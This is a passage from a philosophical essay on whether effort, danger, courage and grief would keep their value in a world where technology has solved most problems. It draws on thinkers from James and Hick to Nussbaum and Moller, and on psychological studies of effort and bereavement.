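Alexander doubts that even the third answer would work. In his weightlifting example, a computer knows exactly how much each athlete will be able to lift. A few people with the best genes compete to follow the perfect training programme. One misses a session to attend his mother's funeral, so another wins the gold medal.

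Team sports would be harder to predict because gusts of wind might still affect a baseball game, so a computer could only give the Boston Red Sox, say, a 78.6% chance of winning. But Alexander also sees a problem with fairness. If athletes have robot bodies, the richest may buy the best one, and if they have biological bodies, parents could arrange the right combination of genes before birth. Officials would have to decide which advantages were unfair, and success might depend mostly on exploiting their definitions.

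The forecast removes the suspense, but the lift is still difficult. If the computer predicts that a woman will lift 140 kilograms after two years of training, she still has to train for two years. On Bradford's theory, the lift could be as great an achievement as if nobody had predicted it. The forecast also depends on her keeping to the programme, so she can still fail by giving up. Alexander gives a good reason to think that solved weightlifting would be dull to watch, but he hasn't shown that it would be pointless to do.

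Losing the suspense would matter more to striving players, who want the outcome to depend on choices they make during the contest. They could refuse to look at the forecast, much as people avoid learning the score of a match they have recorded, but an athlete who knew the forecast existed might find it hard to ignore. Alexander also suggests letting people erase their knowledge of sports science and compete in randomly assigned bodies. That would restore suspense and remove the advantages people had bought, though it would require strong rules against cheating, as cycling already does.

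### What happens to discovery?

Science may be harder to turn into a game than weightlifting. Lederman grew up believing that making a discovery was one of the best things a person could do, and he describes fits of dread at the prospect of machines making all the discoveries. People can still climb a mountain that others have climbed, but they can't be the first to discover something that others already have. When Scott reached the South Pole a month after Amundsen, he called it an "awful place" and regretted arriving "without the reward of priority". His party had made an immense effort, hauling their sledges much of the way themselves, but no amount of effort could now make them first.

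Lederman eventually decides that being first doesn't matter for its own sake. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think less of Fleming's life, because his discovery still saved people who would otherwise have died. He concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, including the joy and understanding they give the discoverer.

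The example shows that being first matters less than scientists tend to think, but Fleming's work was valuable because the aliens hadn't shared theirs. If a machine had already given everyone penicillin, a human who rediscovered it might still gain the joy and understanding that Suits's Seeker was after, but she would have no chance to save anyone with it.

Lederman takes this loss seriously, since he thinks that meeting other people's needs makes a person's own life better. But he calls it a strange narcissism to regret the end of disease because it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero". This seems right as a reply to anyone who would keep the disease, but the would-be hero may still have lost something. Lederman compares the loss to the disappearance of the dialects in his wife's home valley in the Italian Alps, which had separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts and names for each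 stretch of the path to the summer pastures. Older people grieve for the dialects but don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

Lederman suspects his dread comes more from his upbringing than from any permanent human need. He sympathises with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who retired some years after losing to a Google program and said he could never beat it even if he became the best human player. Yet chess has become more popular since a computer beat Garry Kasparov. One reader of Lederman's essay thought most people would never find real meaning in projects that served no need. Another, retired for four years, was happy with films, video games and books and wasn't looking for meaning.

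Lucas Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, gives a reason not to dismiss people like Lee. Meaning depends partly on a person's history, so someone who has spent thirty years becoming a good doctor can't simply exchange medicine for carpentry, even if carpentry is just as worthwhile. Some of the loss may be permanent. The argument is strong for people who live through the change, who are Scripter's focus, but much weaker for children who grow up afterwards.

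One experiment measured a very mild form of this discouragement. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) told some people in the United States and the Netherlands that AI had written a set of advertising slogans, and told others that a human had written them. According to Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, those who thought AI wrote them found the task less meaningful by about 0.07 standard deviations, a very small difference. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to volunteer a slogan of their own, a reduction of roughly an eighth, since only 26% of people volunteered one. But this was a single short task, and few people care about slogans as much as Lee cared about Go.

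### What experiments show about effort

In research published in *Cognition* in 2025, Aidan Campbell, Michael Inzlicht and a colleague tested whether effort makes activities feel more meaningful. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) explain in *Against frictionless AI* that making even a pointless task harder gave people a greater sense of purpose. People also found prose they had written themselves more meaningful than prose ChatGPT had helped them write, and they wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for the more polished version. But meaning followed an inverted U, rising with effort up to a point and then falling.

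Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025), in *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life*, asked whether hobbies could replace some of the purpose that people get from work. They ran five studies, with 2,569 people in total:

| Study | People | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,145 | Rating leisure activities | Effortful ones seemed more meaningful but less enjoyable |
| 2a and 2b | 375 and 389 | Sudoku compared with watching videos | Sudoku felt more meaningful |
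| 3 | 400 | Sudoku compared with an undemanding clicking game | Sudoku felt more meaningful |
| 4 | 260 | Reporting on activities during daily life | Effortful leisure felt meaningful and stayed enjoyable |

Effort seemed to reduce enjoyment in the first study. In the last, which looked at daily life, other activities tended to become less enjoyable as they took more effort, but leisure didn't. That may be because people choose hobbies that involve the kinds of effort they like. The Sudoku experiments are better evidence that effort causes the feeling of meaning, because people in them didn't choose their activity freely. The clicking game also helps to rule out the explanation that any active pastime feels more meaningful than sitting and watching. But Sudoku also provides a sense of progress and a problem to solve, and either could contribute to the feeling of meaning. More effort also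 stopped adding meaning once the effort was already high.

Popular Science's *Study confirms that thinking hard is unpleasant* describes an analysis of 170 studies, covering 358 mental tasks and 4,670 people in 29 countries. The researchers concluded that people generally dislike mental effort, even though they often choose to make it. This might seem to show that meaning requires discomfort.

People can learn to like effort, however. Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasure of effort*, rewarded people for working hard at one mental task and then gave them another with no reward. Afterwards the muscle that people use to smile was more active than usual, which suggests that they took some pleasure in having tried. If training can make effort more pleasant, then effort is unpleasant partly because of how people have learned to feel about it. There may also be easier ways to find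 meaning. Tam et al. (2025), in *Meaning and attention intertwined*, found that people report more meaning when they pay closer attention to what they are doing. Effort may help partly because hard tasks, such as a Sudoku, require close attention.

### From friction to suffering

Zohar and colleagues use research like this to argue more broadly that AI threatens to remove too much friction, which they define as the experience of difficulty in pursuing a goal, often with frustration and corrective feedback. They compare a hiker who walks to a summit with people who take the chairlift. They all see the same view, but only the hiker has learned anything or has reason to feel proud.

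They anticipate the objection that their argument would also count against washing machines. They reply that a washing machine removes tedious work that teaches people little, while a chatbot can take over the thinking that makes an essay someone's own. They cite evidence that people who rely on AI remember less of their own work, gain fewer skills and do worse when they lose access to it. They worry most about the young, who haven't yet learned to persevere, and see much less harm in an experienced worker using AI to save time. These are good reasons for a student to write her own essays now, but some would be weaker in a solved world, where nobody would need the skills and AI would always be available.

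Zohar and colleagues also write that "it is suffering and difficulty that often make life meaningful". Their evidence for difficulty is much better than their evidence for suffering. The studies of Sudoku and writing varied how hard people worked but did not ask anyone to suffer, and a person can enjoy a hard puzzle without suffering. The word "friction" makes difficulty and suffering easy to confuse, because it covers both the difficulty of a task and the frustration that may come with it.

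To test whether suffering itself adds meaning, researchers would have to vary it while keeping effort the same. They could give everyone the same Sudoku and have half the participants solve it with one hand in painfully cold water. The pain must not make the puzzle harder, because any extra meaning might then come from the extra effort. A separate experiment could use equally demanding puzzles, some of which everyone was certain to finish. This would help show whether people value the chance of failure or only the work.

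Even then, the answers would concern how meaningful something feels. Bostrom's wireheaded citizens would give their lives the highest possible rating, but most people who value achievement wouldn't accept that as proof that the citizens had achieved anything. People who have just worked hard may also exaggerate how worthwhile the work was, because it is unpleasant to think they wasted their time. The inverted U makes it hard to extend these findings to severe suffering. If too much effort makes a task feel less meaningful, there is little reason to expect agony to make it feel more meaningful.

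## Do courage and adventure need real danger?

Some people would say that a difficult Sudoku lacks something because it puts nobody in danger. The American philosopher William James felt similarly about Chautauqua, a lakeside resort in New York State where thousands of people spent the summer enjoying lectures, music and exercise. In *What Makes a Life Significant* (1899), he recalls a chorus of seven hundred voices, constantly running soda fountains, and no poverty, drunkenness or police. He went for a day and stayed for a week, enchanted. But on leaving he caught himself sighing with relief and wishing for something savage to restore the balance, "even though it were as bad as an Armenian massacre", a reference to killings that had taken tens of thousands of lives only a few years earlier.

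James decided that Chautauqua had lacked "precipitousness", by which he meant strength, intensity and danger. Good had already beaten evil there, and he thought people needed to see the fight still going on. Then, from a train near Buffalo, he saw a workman at the edge of a tall iron building and realised that he had been looking at life as a remote spectator. Miners, firefighters and railwaymen needed courage every day, but he hadn't noticed because they didn't resemble the heroes of romances. He had wanted the world to contain the kind of danger a reader wants in a novel, though the workman might have preferred to be safer.

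Danger and toil were not enough either. James quotes Walter Wyckoff, who took a job as an unskilled labourer demolishing buildings and found the work monotonous, with no pride or sense of achievement in it. James concluded that a significant life combines some ideal with courage and endurance, or with "some man's or woman's pains". By "pains" he seems to mean mostly effort, which he expected people to keep making however society changed. He even guessed that the holidaymakers at Chautauqua had some hidden virtue they could rely on if they needed it.

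### Would you join a world that might fail?

James returned to danger in *Pragmatism and Religion*, the last lecture in his book *Pragmatism* (1907). He imagines the world's creator offering you, before creation, the chance to take part in it. The world will turn out well only if everyone in it does their best, and nobody can promise that they will. The creator calls it "a real adventure, with real danger". James thinks any healthy-minded person would join, though he admits that people who are exhausted or in despair might want a universe where they could give up. He is willing that there should be "real losses and real losers".

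The offer is an easier test than it seems, because anyone who declines goes back to not existing. Someone could prefer a dangerous life to no life at all and still prefer a safe life to both. Everyone in the thought experiment also gets a choice that the real world's losers never had.

James likes this world because its future depends on what people do. He doesn't want anyone to preserve evil for the sake of the struggle. He wants to get rid of it, "helping to make a universe that shall forget its very place and name", whereas some philosophers of his time thought evil was a necessary part of a perfect whole. He doesn't discuss how people should live if they ever finished that job.

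### The soul-making argument

John Hick (1963), in *Philosophy of Religion*, argues that people in a perfectly safe world could not become good. Hick was a British philosopher defending belief in God, and his argument is a theodicy:

1. God made the world so that free but immature people could grow into good ones, not to keep them comfortable.
2. People have to develop this goodness freely, starting from imperfection.
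3. In a world where nobody could come to harm, no action would be wrong and nobody would need help. Courage would have no point, and people couldn't even form the idea of kindness.
4. So a world in which people can become good must contain real dangers, and the possibility of pain, failure and sorrow.

According to *Notes on Hick's "Soul-Making Theodicy"* (2008), Hick thinks the second step is a matter of logic, so even God couldn't create such goodness ready-made. He supports the third step by describing a paradise where a murderer's knife turns to paper, a robbed bank fills up with money again, and a falling climber floats to the ground. God would have to keep suspending the laws of nature, so there would be no science, and people would drift through life as if in a dream.

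The example is too extreme to tell us much about safer worlds in general. A rope can save a falling climber without any change to gravity. A society with excellent ropes and medicine could still have science, and its citizens could still wrong one another by breaking promises or abandoning friends. Hick also allows that other trials could replace the ones in our world, so he isn't defending cancer or earthquakes in particular. *God and the Problem of Evil* grants his premises about souls but concludes that they can't justify the kinds or amount of evil we see.

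Richard Swinburne (1995) argues in *The Problem of Evil* that he wouldn't have much responsibility for you if he could decide whether to give you a camcorder but could never hurt you or stunt your growth. Similarly, a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but steps in the moment anything goes wrong, hasn't really delegated the job. Swinburne uses this argument against people who would prefer a world with only moderate troubles, such as diseases that never kill and accidents that disable people for a year or two. He calls such a world a "toy-world", where things matter but not very much.

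Swinburne is right that people who can't do serious harm have less responsibility. But two years in bed would matter a great deal to the patient, and so would a friend who helped her through them. People in a universe where suffering could last a thousand years might call our world a toy, but we wouldn't conclude that parents here have little responsibility for their children. Swinburne says that God would be mad to allow endless suffering, and points out that earthly suffering lasts about eighty years at most. He therefore accepts that a limit on suffering needn't make life trivial, and he disagrees with the moderates about where the limit should be.

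### What the Greek gods lack

The gods of Greek myth are nearly as safe as the people in Hick's paradise. In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), Martha Nussbaum argues that immortals couldn't have several of our virtues, at least as we know them. As John Martin Fischer explains in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* (1999), she thinks courage is a way of acting in the face of death, moderation is for beings whom excess can make ill, and justice and generosity are about sharing things that people need to live. She also thinks that if children didn't need parents to survive, human relationships would become optional and playful, like those of Homer's gods. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her earlier, broader claim that "each salient Aristotelian virtue seems inseparable from a risk of harm". Urquhart's *Human Order* suggests that the gods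 find mortals so interesting because they see something beautiful in them that they lack themselves.

But the gods do feel pain. In the *Iliad*, the mortal Diomedes wounds Ares, the god of war, who bellows as loudly as ten thousand men and complains to Zeus. A divine healer treats him, and he is soon sitting happily at Zeus's side. Readers tend to find the scene comic because the wound can't do Ares any lasting harm. If Nussbaum is right about the gods, they have nothing serious at stake, and more pain wouldn't make them brave.

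Fischer replies that immortals could show courage in the face of terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from people they love. They could also fail at things they cared about. He jokes about the humiliation of having lived for ages and published only one paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Most of these threats are serious harms, so he shows that courage doesn't need mortality, but not that it can do without danger. His milder examples support the further claim that courage doesn't need the risk of serious harm. A scientist needs courage to tell her colleagues that the result they are celebrating is her own mistake, even if she risks only their good opinion.

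Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that ideas such as harm, illness, safety and gain get much of their content from our knowledge that we could die at any moment and will certainly die eventually. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher points out that Scheffler's argument concerns a life that cannot end. People who never aged but could still die by falling off a cliff would face some of the danger Scheffler has in mind, though Danaher expects their values to change too.

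In *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, Oskam and Buben (2026) argue that even people who could never die could lose anything except their lives, and might have to regret the loss forever. They are replying to Scheffler, whose view implies that such people would have little at stake in firefighting or skydiving. A simpler reply is that a firefighter who couldn't die would still have a great deal at stake if the people inside the building could. Scheffler can hardly object to giving other people this much weight, since he argues in *Fear, Death, and Confidence* that our confidence in our values depends far more on other people surviving us than on our own survival.

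### The firefighter objection

Firefighters are admirable because they deal with fires. No town would start fires to keep them brave, and if better wiring halved the number of fires, hardly anyone would regret the lost heroism. Perhaps people likewise need courage and compassion only because the world is dangerous.

Hume thought that one virtue, justice, depends on scarcity. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a world so abundant that nobody needed property. He thought justice would be useless there, but the other social virtues would flourish more than ever. The Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares Scheffler's view of time with John Rawls's later version of Hume's idea, that justice arises only where resources are moderately scarce. A person can accept Rawls's claim without wanting shortages to continue.

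Defenders of danger can reply that people admire courage even when it achieves nothing. A firefighter who searches a burning house and comes out alone is just as brave as one who comes out with a child. This shows that courage has some value besides its results, but not that the value is large enough to justify the fire. Thomas Hurka, in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), argues that a good attitude towards an evil is always less good than the evil is bad. If a man breaks his leg, his neighbour's compassion is good, but it would have been better if he hadn't broken it.

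Swinburne disagrees, arguing that every small reduction in the number of sufferers also slightly reduces the number of people who can make serious good choices. He particularly values the choice of whether to devote one's life to medical research, which requires real diseases. But a researcher looks for a cure because she thinks the world would be better without the disease. If a cure did as much harm by removing opportunities for such choices as it did good by relieving suffering, she would be wasting her time, and her dedication would be hard to admire.

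Swinburne also offers a thought experiment in which you choose, before you are born, between two lives of a few minutes each. One has pleasure like that of heroin and affects nobody else, and the other has pain like that of childbirth but benefits other people for years. He thinks the painful life is obviously better. Many people would agree, but he leaves out a third option, a few minutes of pleasure that benefit others just as much. Anyone who would choose that option cares about being useful and would accept the pain only if there were no other way to help.

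### Is it enough to believe in the danger?

Suppose a woman sees smoke pouring from a house and runs in. Whether she is brave depends on what she thinks is happening:

| What is happening | What she believes | Does she show courage? | Does she save anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house is on fire and a child is inside | The same | Yes | Yes |
| The house is on fire, but the child has left by the back door | The child is still inside | Yes | No |
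| A film crew is using a smoke machine | The house is on fire and a child is inside | Yes | No |
| The house is on fire and a child is inside | A film crew is using a smoke machine, and she wants to watch | No | Yes, if she happens to find the child |

Courage seems to depend on believed danger. A world could therefore contain as much of it as ours does without anyone being at risk, as long as people didn't know they were safe. Swinburne considers a world like this, in which other people only appear to be in pain, and gives two good reasons why God shouldn't create it. Nobody would have real responsibility for anyone else, and it would be wrong to let people make great sacrifices for others who didn't need help. The woman who ran into the film set was brave, but she would be right to be angry if the crew had tricked her on purpose.

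They have less force when a person chooses her own illusion. A climber could ask to forget, for one afternoon, that a net would catch her. She would have consented to the deception, and nobody else's safety would depend on her. Oskam and Buben mention a related suggestion by Preston Greene, that the appearance of limited time might be enough to preserve the values of mortals. The net would remove the climber's risk of death but not her suffering, since she would be as frightened as if it weren't there. Afterwards she could truthfully say that she had been brave, but not that she had been in danger.

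Courage may not require fear either. Jo Cameron, who feels almost no pain or anxiety, could know that a rescue might kill her and attempt it anyway because she cared about the person in trouble. She would be accepting the same risk for the same reason as a terrified rescuer, although some people would hesitate to call this courage because she had no fear to overcome. The person she saved would have as much reason to be grateful.

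### Courage that nobody tests

A lifeguard could work at a quiet lake for forty years and never have to rescue anyone. If she would have gone in after any of the swimmers, she is still brave, just as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. James seems to have credited the holidaymakers at Chautauqua with this sort of virtue. If untested courage counts, a safe world could be full of brave people.

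It would be hard to tell who they were, and they might not know themselves. A lifeguard who has saved a child has also done something that a lifeguard at a quiet lake hasn't, and she may reasonably be proud of it. On Wolf's account of meaning, which requires people to act on what they love, the rescue could make her life more meaningful. But if the lifeguard at the quiet lake wished that a child had nearly drowned so that she could have made a rescue too, we would doubt that she cared about the swimmers.

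It is also unclear how people in a safe world would become brave. Swinburne quotes Aristotle's remark that people become brave by doing brave acts, but small acts may be enough. Someone afraid of heights can start on a low wall, and someone afraid of disapproval can start by disagreeing with people in a meeting. Advanced technology might even give people courage directly. Hick would object that they hadn't developed it freely, and he might be right that they would deserve less credit. But some children are generous without ever having struggled to be, and hardly anyone thinks they needed to be selfish first.

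### The people who do not grow

The American philosopher and Episcopal priest Marilyn McCord Adams thought explanations like Hick's and Swinburne's couldn't deal with the worst suffering. In *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999), she defines horrendous evils as those that give us reason to doubt whether the life of a person who suffers or commits them could be a great good to that person overall. Her examples include slow death by starvation and torture meant to destroy someone's personality. She argues that God would have to be good to each of these people, not just make a world that is good on the whole.

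By her standard, Hick's argument has a problem with how hardship is distributed. The argument would be more convincing if everyone received hardship in amounts they could learn from. But a two-year-old who dies of burns has no chance to develop fortitude, and torture can destroy the abilities a person would need to grow. Meanwhile, plenty of complacent people never face serious hardship. Courage can even make the distribution worse. First Things' *Friendship and Tragedy* describes Nussbaum's view that courage, political commitment and love of friends expose good people to harm more often than bad people.

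Swinburne answers that being of use to others is a great good, even when it happens unknowingly and against one's will. On his view, a passenger who dies in a rail crash is of use if the crash leads to better signals, and starving people are of use to the rich, who would otherwise have no chance to become generous. This is partly true, because bereaved families do take comfort in thinking that someone didn't die in vain. But Swinburne admits that they normally still regard the death as bad on balance. They would be horrified to learn that somebody had let the trains collide to improve the signals. And if the rich man ignores the people starving on his doorstep, they have suffered to give him an opportunity he wasted.

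According to Swinburne, God may allow an evil only under four conditions:

- There is no other morally permissible way to achieve some good.
- God does bring about that good.
- God has the right to allow the evil.
- The expected benefit is greater than the expected harm.

God has this right because he is the source of everything good in people's lives, as parents are to a smaller degree for their children. God must also give each person more good than harm overall, if necessary by compensating them after death. Hick, in *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, likewise says that a Christian theodicy needs a life after death, in which soul-making may continue. Adams thinks that only closeness to God could make a life containing horrors good for the person who lived it. People who want to keep severe suffering for secular reasons can't use any of these answers, and neither could a superintelligence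 that had God's power to prevent suffering but couldn't provide an afterlife.

Some Christians reject the argument anyway. Gould, in *Is Evil Necessary for Soul-Making?*, accepts that hardship can make people stronger, but objects to treating evil as a functional part of God's good creation.

### Danger that people choose

The problem of distribution is much smaller if only volunteers face danger. In "The Value of Dangerous Sport" (2005), the philosopher J. S. Russell argues that sports like mountaineering test a person's body, judgement, emotions and will together, at the limits of what she can do, which safer activities seldom do.

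Alex Honnold's 2017 climb of El Capitan, a cliff about 900 metres high in California, supports this view. He had practised the route many times with a rope before he climbed it without one. The moves were the same, but people admire the ropeless climb far more because he had to make them calmly when a slip would have killed him. Yet Honnold practised to reduce the risk, and he had abandoned an attempt the previous autumn because it didn't feel right, so he wasn't trying to make the climb as dangerous as possible.

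We can test whether danger adds value by separating it from the climbing. Suppose a woman climbs a cliff with a rope, but first enters a lottery that gives her a one-in-a-thousand chance of being shot. Her risk may be as great as if she had climbed without the rope, but nobody would think the lottery made her climb better. Danger seems to improve a climb only when the climber's skill and nerve help determine whether she survives. Climbers can test much of the same skill and nerve with less danger. In deep-water soloing, they climb sea cliffs without ropes and, if they fall, usually land safely in the water. It can still be difficult and frightening, though few people would rank it with Honnold's climb.

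In a solved world, a climber might always be able to call for rescue. The Italian mountaineer Reinhold Messner made a similar complaint about equipment in 1971, saying that modern climbers carried their courage in their rucksacks in the form of bolts. A climber who can summon help at any moment, even halfway through a fall, mainly risks having to give up, because the cliff can't kill her unless she refuses help. If she switches off the rescue system before she starts and can't switch it back on, the danger is real, and the climb isn't a sham just because she could have avoided that danger. People admire Messner and Peter Habeler for climbing Everest without bottled oxygen in 1978, even though they could have used it.

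A climber's courage differs from a firefighter's. The firefighter accepts danger to rescue a child and would gladly take a safer way in, while the climber accepts it for the sake of a better climb. That can be a good enough reason to risk her own life, but it is weaker if she has young children.

She would also have more to lose than climbers do now. A climber who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of death every year has a 96% chance of surviving forty years. If she never aged and kept climbing for a thousand years, her chance of surviving would be about 37%, and she could lose centuries of life in an early fall. Many people in a solved world might decide to leave the rescue system on.

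## Does love need the possibility of grief?

When a climber falls to her death, the people who loved her grieve, and many would say they could have avoided this only by not loving her. The best-known version of this idea comes from Queen Elizabeth II, who said after the September 11 attacks that grief is the price we pay for love. According to Australian Book Review, she shortened a sentence that the psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes wrote in 1972 and left out his word "perhaps".

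Calling grief a price doesn't make it valuable, since people are usually glad when a price comes down. Anyone who thinks this one can't come down may be making any of three claims:

- Love requires that a person would grieve if she lost the one she loves.
- Love requires that she could lose them.
- Love requires that she does lose them in the end.

C. S. Lewis, who wrote a memoir of grief after his wife died, came close to claiming that love requires actual loss. *Love and Other Emotions Across Time* (Tillman, 2025) quotes him calling bereavement "a universal and integral part of our experience of love", which follows marriage as autumn follows summer. But suppose a mother dies at ninety while all her children are alive. She would have grieved terribly if one of them had died, and nobody would doubt her love just because she was spared that grief. Most parents hope to die before their children.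 Lewis may have meant only that love continues through bereavement, which could be true even if people who escape bereavement miss nothing.

A story in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* helps test whether love needs loss to be at least possible. The gods offer an old couple, Baucis and Philemon, whatever they want. The couple ask to die in the same hour, so that neither will have to see the other's tomb, and the gods agree. From then on they know that neither will outlive the other, but it would be strange to think they loved each other less after the promise.

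They had already spent decades in danger of losing each other. Suppose another couple had the same guarantee from the day they met, and were also certain never to part. They might take each other for granted and put off saying kind things. That would be a pity, but plenty of mortal couples do the same, and we don't conclude that they feel no love. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that caring about something makes people vulnerable to losses. This couple would still be vulnerable in many ways, because if one were ill or humiliated, the other would mind. Each would also be heartbroken if the guarantee failed, even though it never will.

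If two lovers will never part, the reason matters. If neither will ever want to leave, they seem to lack nothing. If something would stop them from leaving, neither can be sure that the other stays out of love.

Love can exist without actual loss, and probably without any danger of death. The claim that someone who loves a person would grieve if that person died is more plausible, but many loving husbands and wives grieve much less than people expect.

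### How much bereaved people grieve

Most researchers recruit bereaved people after the death, so they can't easily tell who was already unhappy. Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues (2002), in *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief*, had data on 205 people from several years before their husband or wife died, and from 6 and 18 months after. They found five patterns. Grieving and then gradually recovering, which people tend to think of as normal, was fairly uncommon. Other people grieved for much longer, had been depressed all along, or had been depressed before the death and improved after it. The largest group, 46% of the sample, showed little depression at any of these points and few grief symptoms such as intense yearning, a pattern the researchers call resilience. Some of these people may still have suffered badly for a few weeks, since the first interview after the death came at six months.

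Larger studies have found similar variety. In *Grief trajectories and long-term health effects in bereaved relatives*, Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) followed 1,735 relatives of terminally ill people in Denmark. They measured grief with the PG-13 questionnaire before the death and again six months and three years after it. More than a third had few symptoms all three times. Most of the others felt worst before the death and improved afterwards, but 107 people, or 6%, had severe symptoms throughout. Over the following seven years, these 107 died at nearly twice the rate of the relatives with few symptoms, even after adjustments for age and illness. They had also used more health care before their bereavement, so grief may not explain the whole difference.

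Psychiatrists now diagnose some of the most severe grief as prolonged grief disorder. The patient longs for the dead person or can't stop thinking about them, is in intense emotional pain, and has trouble functioning for much longer than is expected in their culture. The diagnosis requires at least six months of this under the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, and at least twelve under the American manual, DSM-5-TR.

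Estimates of how common prolonged grief disorder is differ widely. Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, estimates that 3 to 4% of bereaved adults have it, based on representative samples. *On the Classification and Reporting of Prolonged Grief* gives the exact figures from one of these samples. Nafarieh, Krüger and colleagues (2025), in *The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder*, reviewed 35 studies of various groups, and Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined 13 studies of people bereaved during the pandemic.

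| People studied | Share with probable prolonged grief disorder | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bereaved adults in one representative sample | 4.2% by ICD-11 rules, 3.3% by DSM-5-TR rules | Self-report on an extended version of the PG-13 |
| Bereaved adults in nine estimates | 1.5% to 15.3%, with a median of 6.9% | Various questionnaires, scored by ICD-11 rules |
| Bereaved parents | Median of 29% | Various questionnaires and scoring rules |
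| People bereaved during the pandemic | About a quarter | Various questionnaires, with older ones in 6 of the 13 studies |

Eisma thinks the pandemic figure is much too high. At least 10 of the 13 studies used people who were easy to recruit, and the people suffering most may be the most likely to volunteer. An earlier review found a rate of 16% in samples like these and 5% in random samples. The older questionnaires also don't fit the current definitions well. The PG-13, for example, has no question about preoccupation with the person who died, a core symptom.

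The figure for parents may be too high for similar reasons, but it is a reason not to generalize from widows and widowers, many of them elderly, to all bereaved people.

### Does a quick recovery mean that the dead mattered less?

In *Love and Death* (2007), Dan Moller finds research like Bonanno's depressing, but he rejects the cynical inference that most people never loved their husbands and wives very much. People who would risk their lives for a spouse can still recover within months of losing them. Academics who fail to get tenure also recover faster than they expect, though they certainly wanted it. Moller concludes that people can care deeply about something and still adapt quickly to its loss.

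Moller himself worries about how much we matter to one another. If a baseball player leaves his team and its results don't change, he was less important than he thought. Similarly, if a widower is soon happy again, and perhaps remarried, his wife may have been less important to him than she believed. Moller thinks the evidence suggests that others can fairly easily fill her role as companion and confidante, though they can't replace her entirely, since every person is unique.

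The baseball comparison is doubtful. A team wants a player because he helps it win, so if it wins as often without him, it has what it wanted. A man who loves his wife wants her as well as the happiness she brings him, so if he becomes happy again after she dies, he still doesn't have her. She would probably also hope that he recovers, since few people who love their husbands would want them to be miserable for thirty years as proof of devotion. Moller could reply that she can hope for his recovery and still find it a little sad that he will recover.

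Moller also thinks that people lose insight as they recover from grief. In his view, we perceive value partly through our emotions, so a widower whose grief has faded knows that his wife is dead but no longer fully takes in what he has lost. Moller quotes Proust, who observed that we dread being parted from people we love, but dread even more that one day we will not mind.

To show that nearly everyone shares some of this unease, Moller imagines a species he calls the Super-resilient. They would make great sacrifices for their spouses, but when one of them dies, the other shrugs and checks what is on television. He also imagines the Sub-resilient, who still feel a loss fifty years later as keenly as they did at first. They are miserable and think we are shallow. Moller doesn't recommend that we become like them, and he accepts that our present resilience may be best overall. He argues only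 that anyone who finds the Super-resilient disturbing should admit that recovery has a downside.

But the Super-resilient stop caring as well as hurting, and their indifference may be what disturbs us. If a widow from a species that never feels agony at a death spent months reading her husband's letters, finished the garden he had planned, and made sure their grandchildren knew what he was like, we would be much less inclined to call her shallow. In a reply to Moller, Aaron Smuts (2015) argues that resilience dismays us more because we would stop caring about the person than because we would lose sight of how much they once mattered. If he is right, this widow has avoided the main problem. We can't tell from low scores for depression and yearning whether Bonanno's resilient widows and widowers also still cared.

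### Grief as a source of self-knowledge

In *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, Cholbi (2018) agrees with Moller that grief can give people insight, but thinks he focuses too much on the pain. Grief usually includes anger and anxiety as well as sadness, and sometimes joy. Cholbi describes it as a long period of attention to a relationship that can't go on as before. The mourner has to work out what the relationship will be now, and because people partly define themselves by those they love, doing so may teach her a good deal about herself.

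His example is a woman who became a doctor to imitate a parent. When the parent dies, she may realise that she chose medicine to win an approval she can no longer get. Or she may decide it was a good choice made for a poor reason. On this account, a quick recovery is regrettable only if the person stops grieving before learning anything.

Cholbi considers some suffering essential to grief, but he finds no regular connection between how much people suffer and how much they learn about themselves. People who had an open, mature relationship with the person who died may do little more than miss them, and may come to understand themselves with only modest distress. He also says divorce or estrangement can teach people the same things. Self-knowledge may therefore be a reason to grieve attentively when someone dies, but it is hardly a reason to want people to die, or to think that love would be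 incomplete if they didn't.

### A pill that prevents grief

In the *New Yorker*, Louis Menand imagined a pill that would relieve a bereaved person's sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite without weakening their love or memories. If a widow will feel better in six months anyway, should she take the pill and feel better today?

The philosopher Sean Greenberg (2010) would take a pill for grief without hesitation, as he would take aspirin for a headache, though he found that most people he asked would not. Unlike a headache, grief is about something, namely a death. Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, argues that a loss gives people a reason to feel grief, and that this reason normally outweighs their reason to feel better. He says few of us would think it right to prevent grief with a nice holiday, even if that worked.

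Yet Kahane doesn't oppose mood-improving drugs in general. He points out that most people adapt to bereavement so quickly that their feelings already fail to match their losses, so the drugs wouldn't be corrupting a perfectly ordered emotional life. He also favours relieving grief that is longer or more intense than the loss calls for, which would include prolonged grief disorder. He notes, too, that some people might need a drug to help them grieve.

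A widow who skips six months of grief might also miss what she would have done in that time. Jennifer Church, disagreeing with Greenberg, suggests that painful feelings make people spend more time on thoughts that matter, and that grief keeps longing alive. This is a good reason not to take the pill and go straight back to work, but it is a weaker objection if the widow takes half a pill at night to sleep and spends the next day with her husband's photographs.

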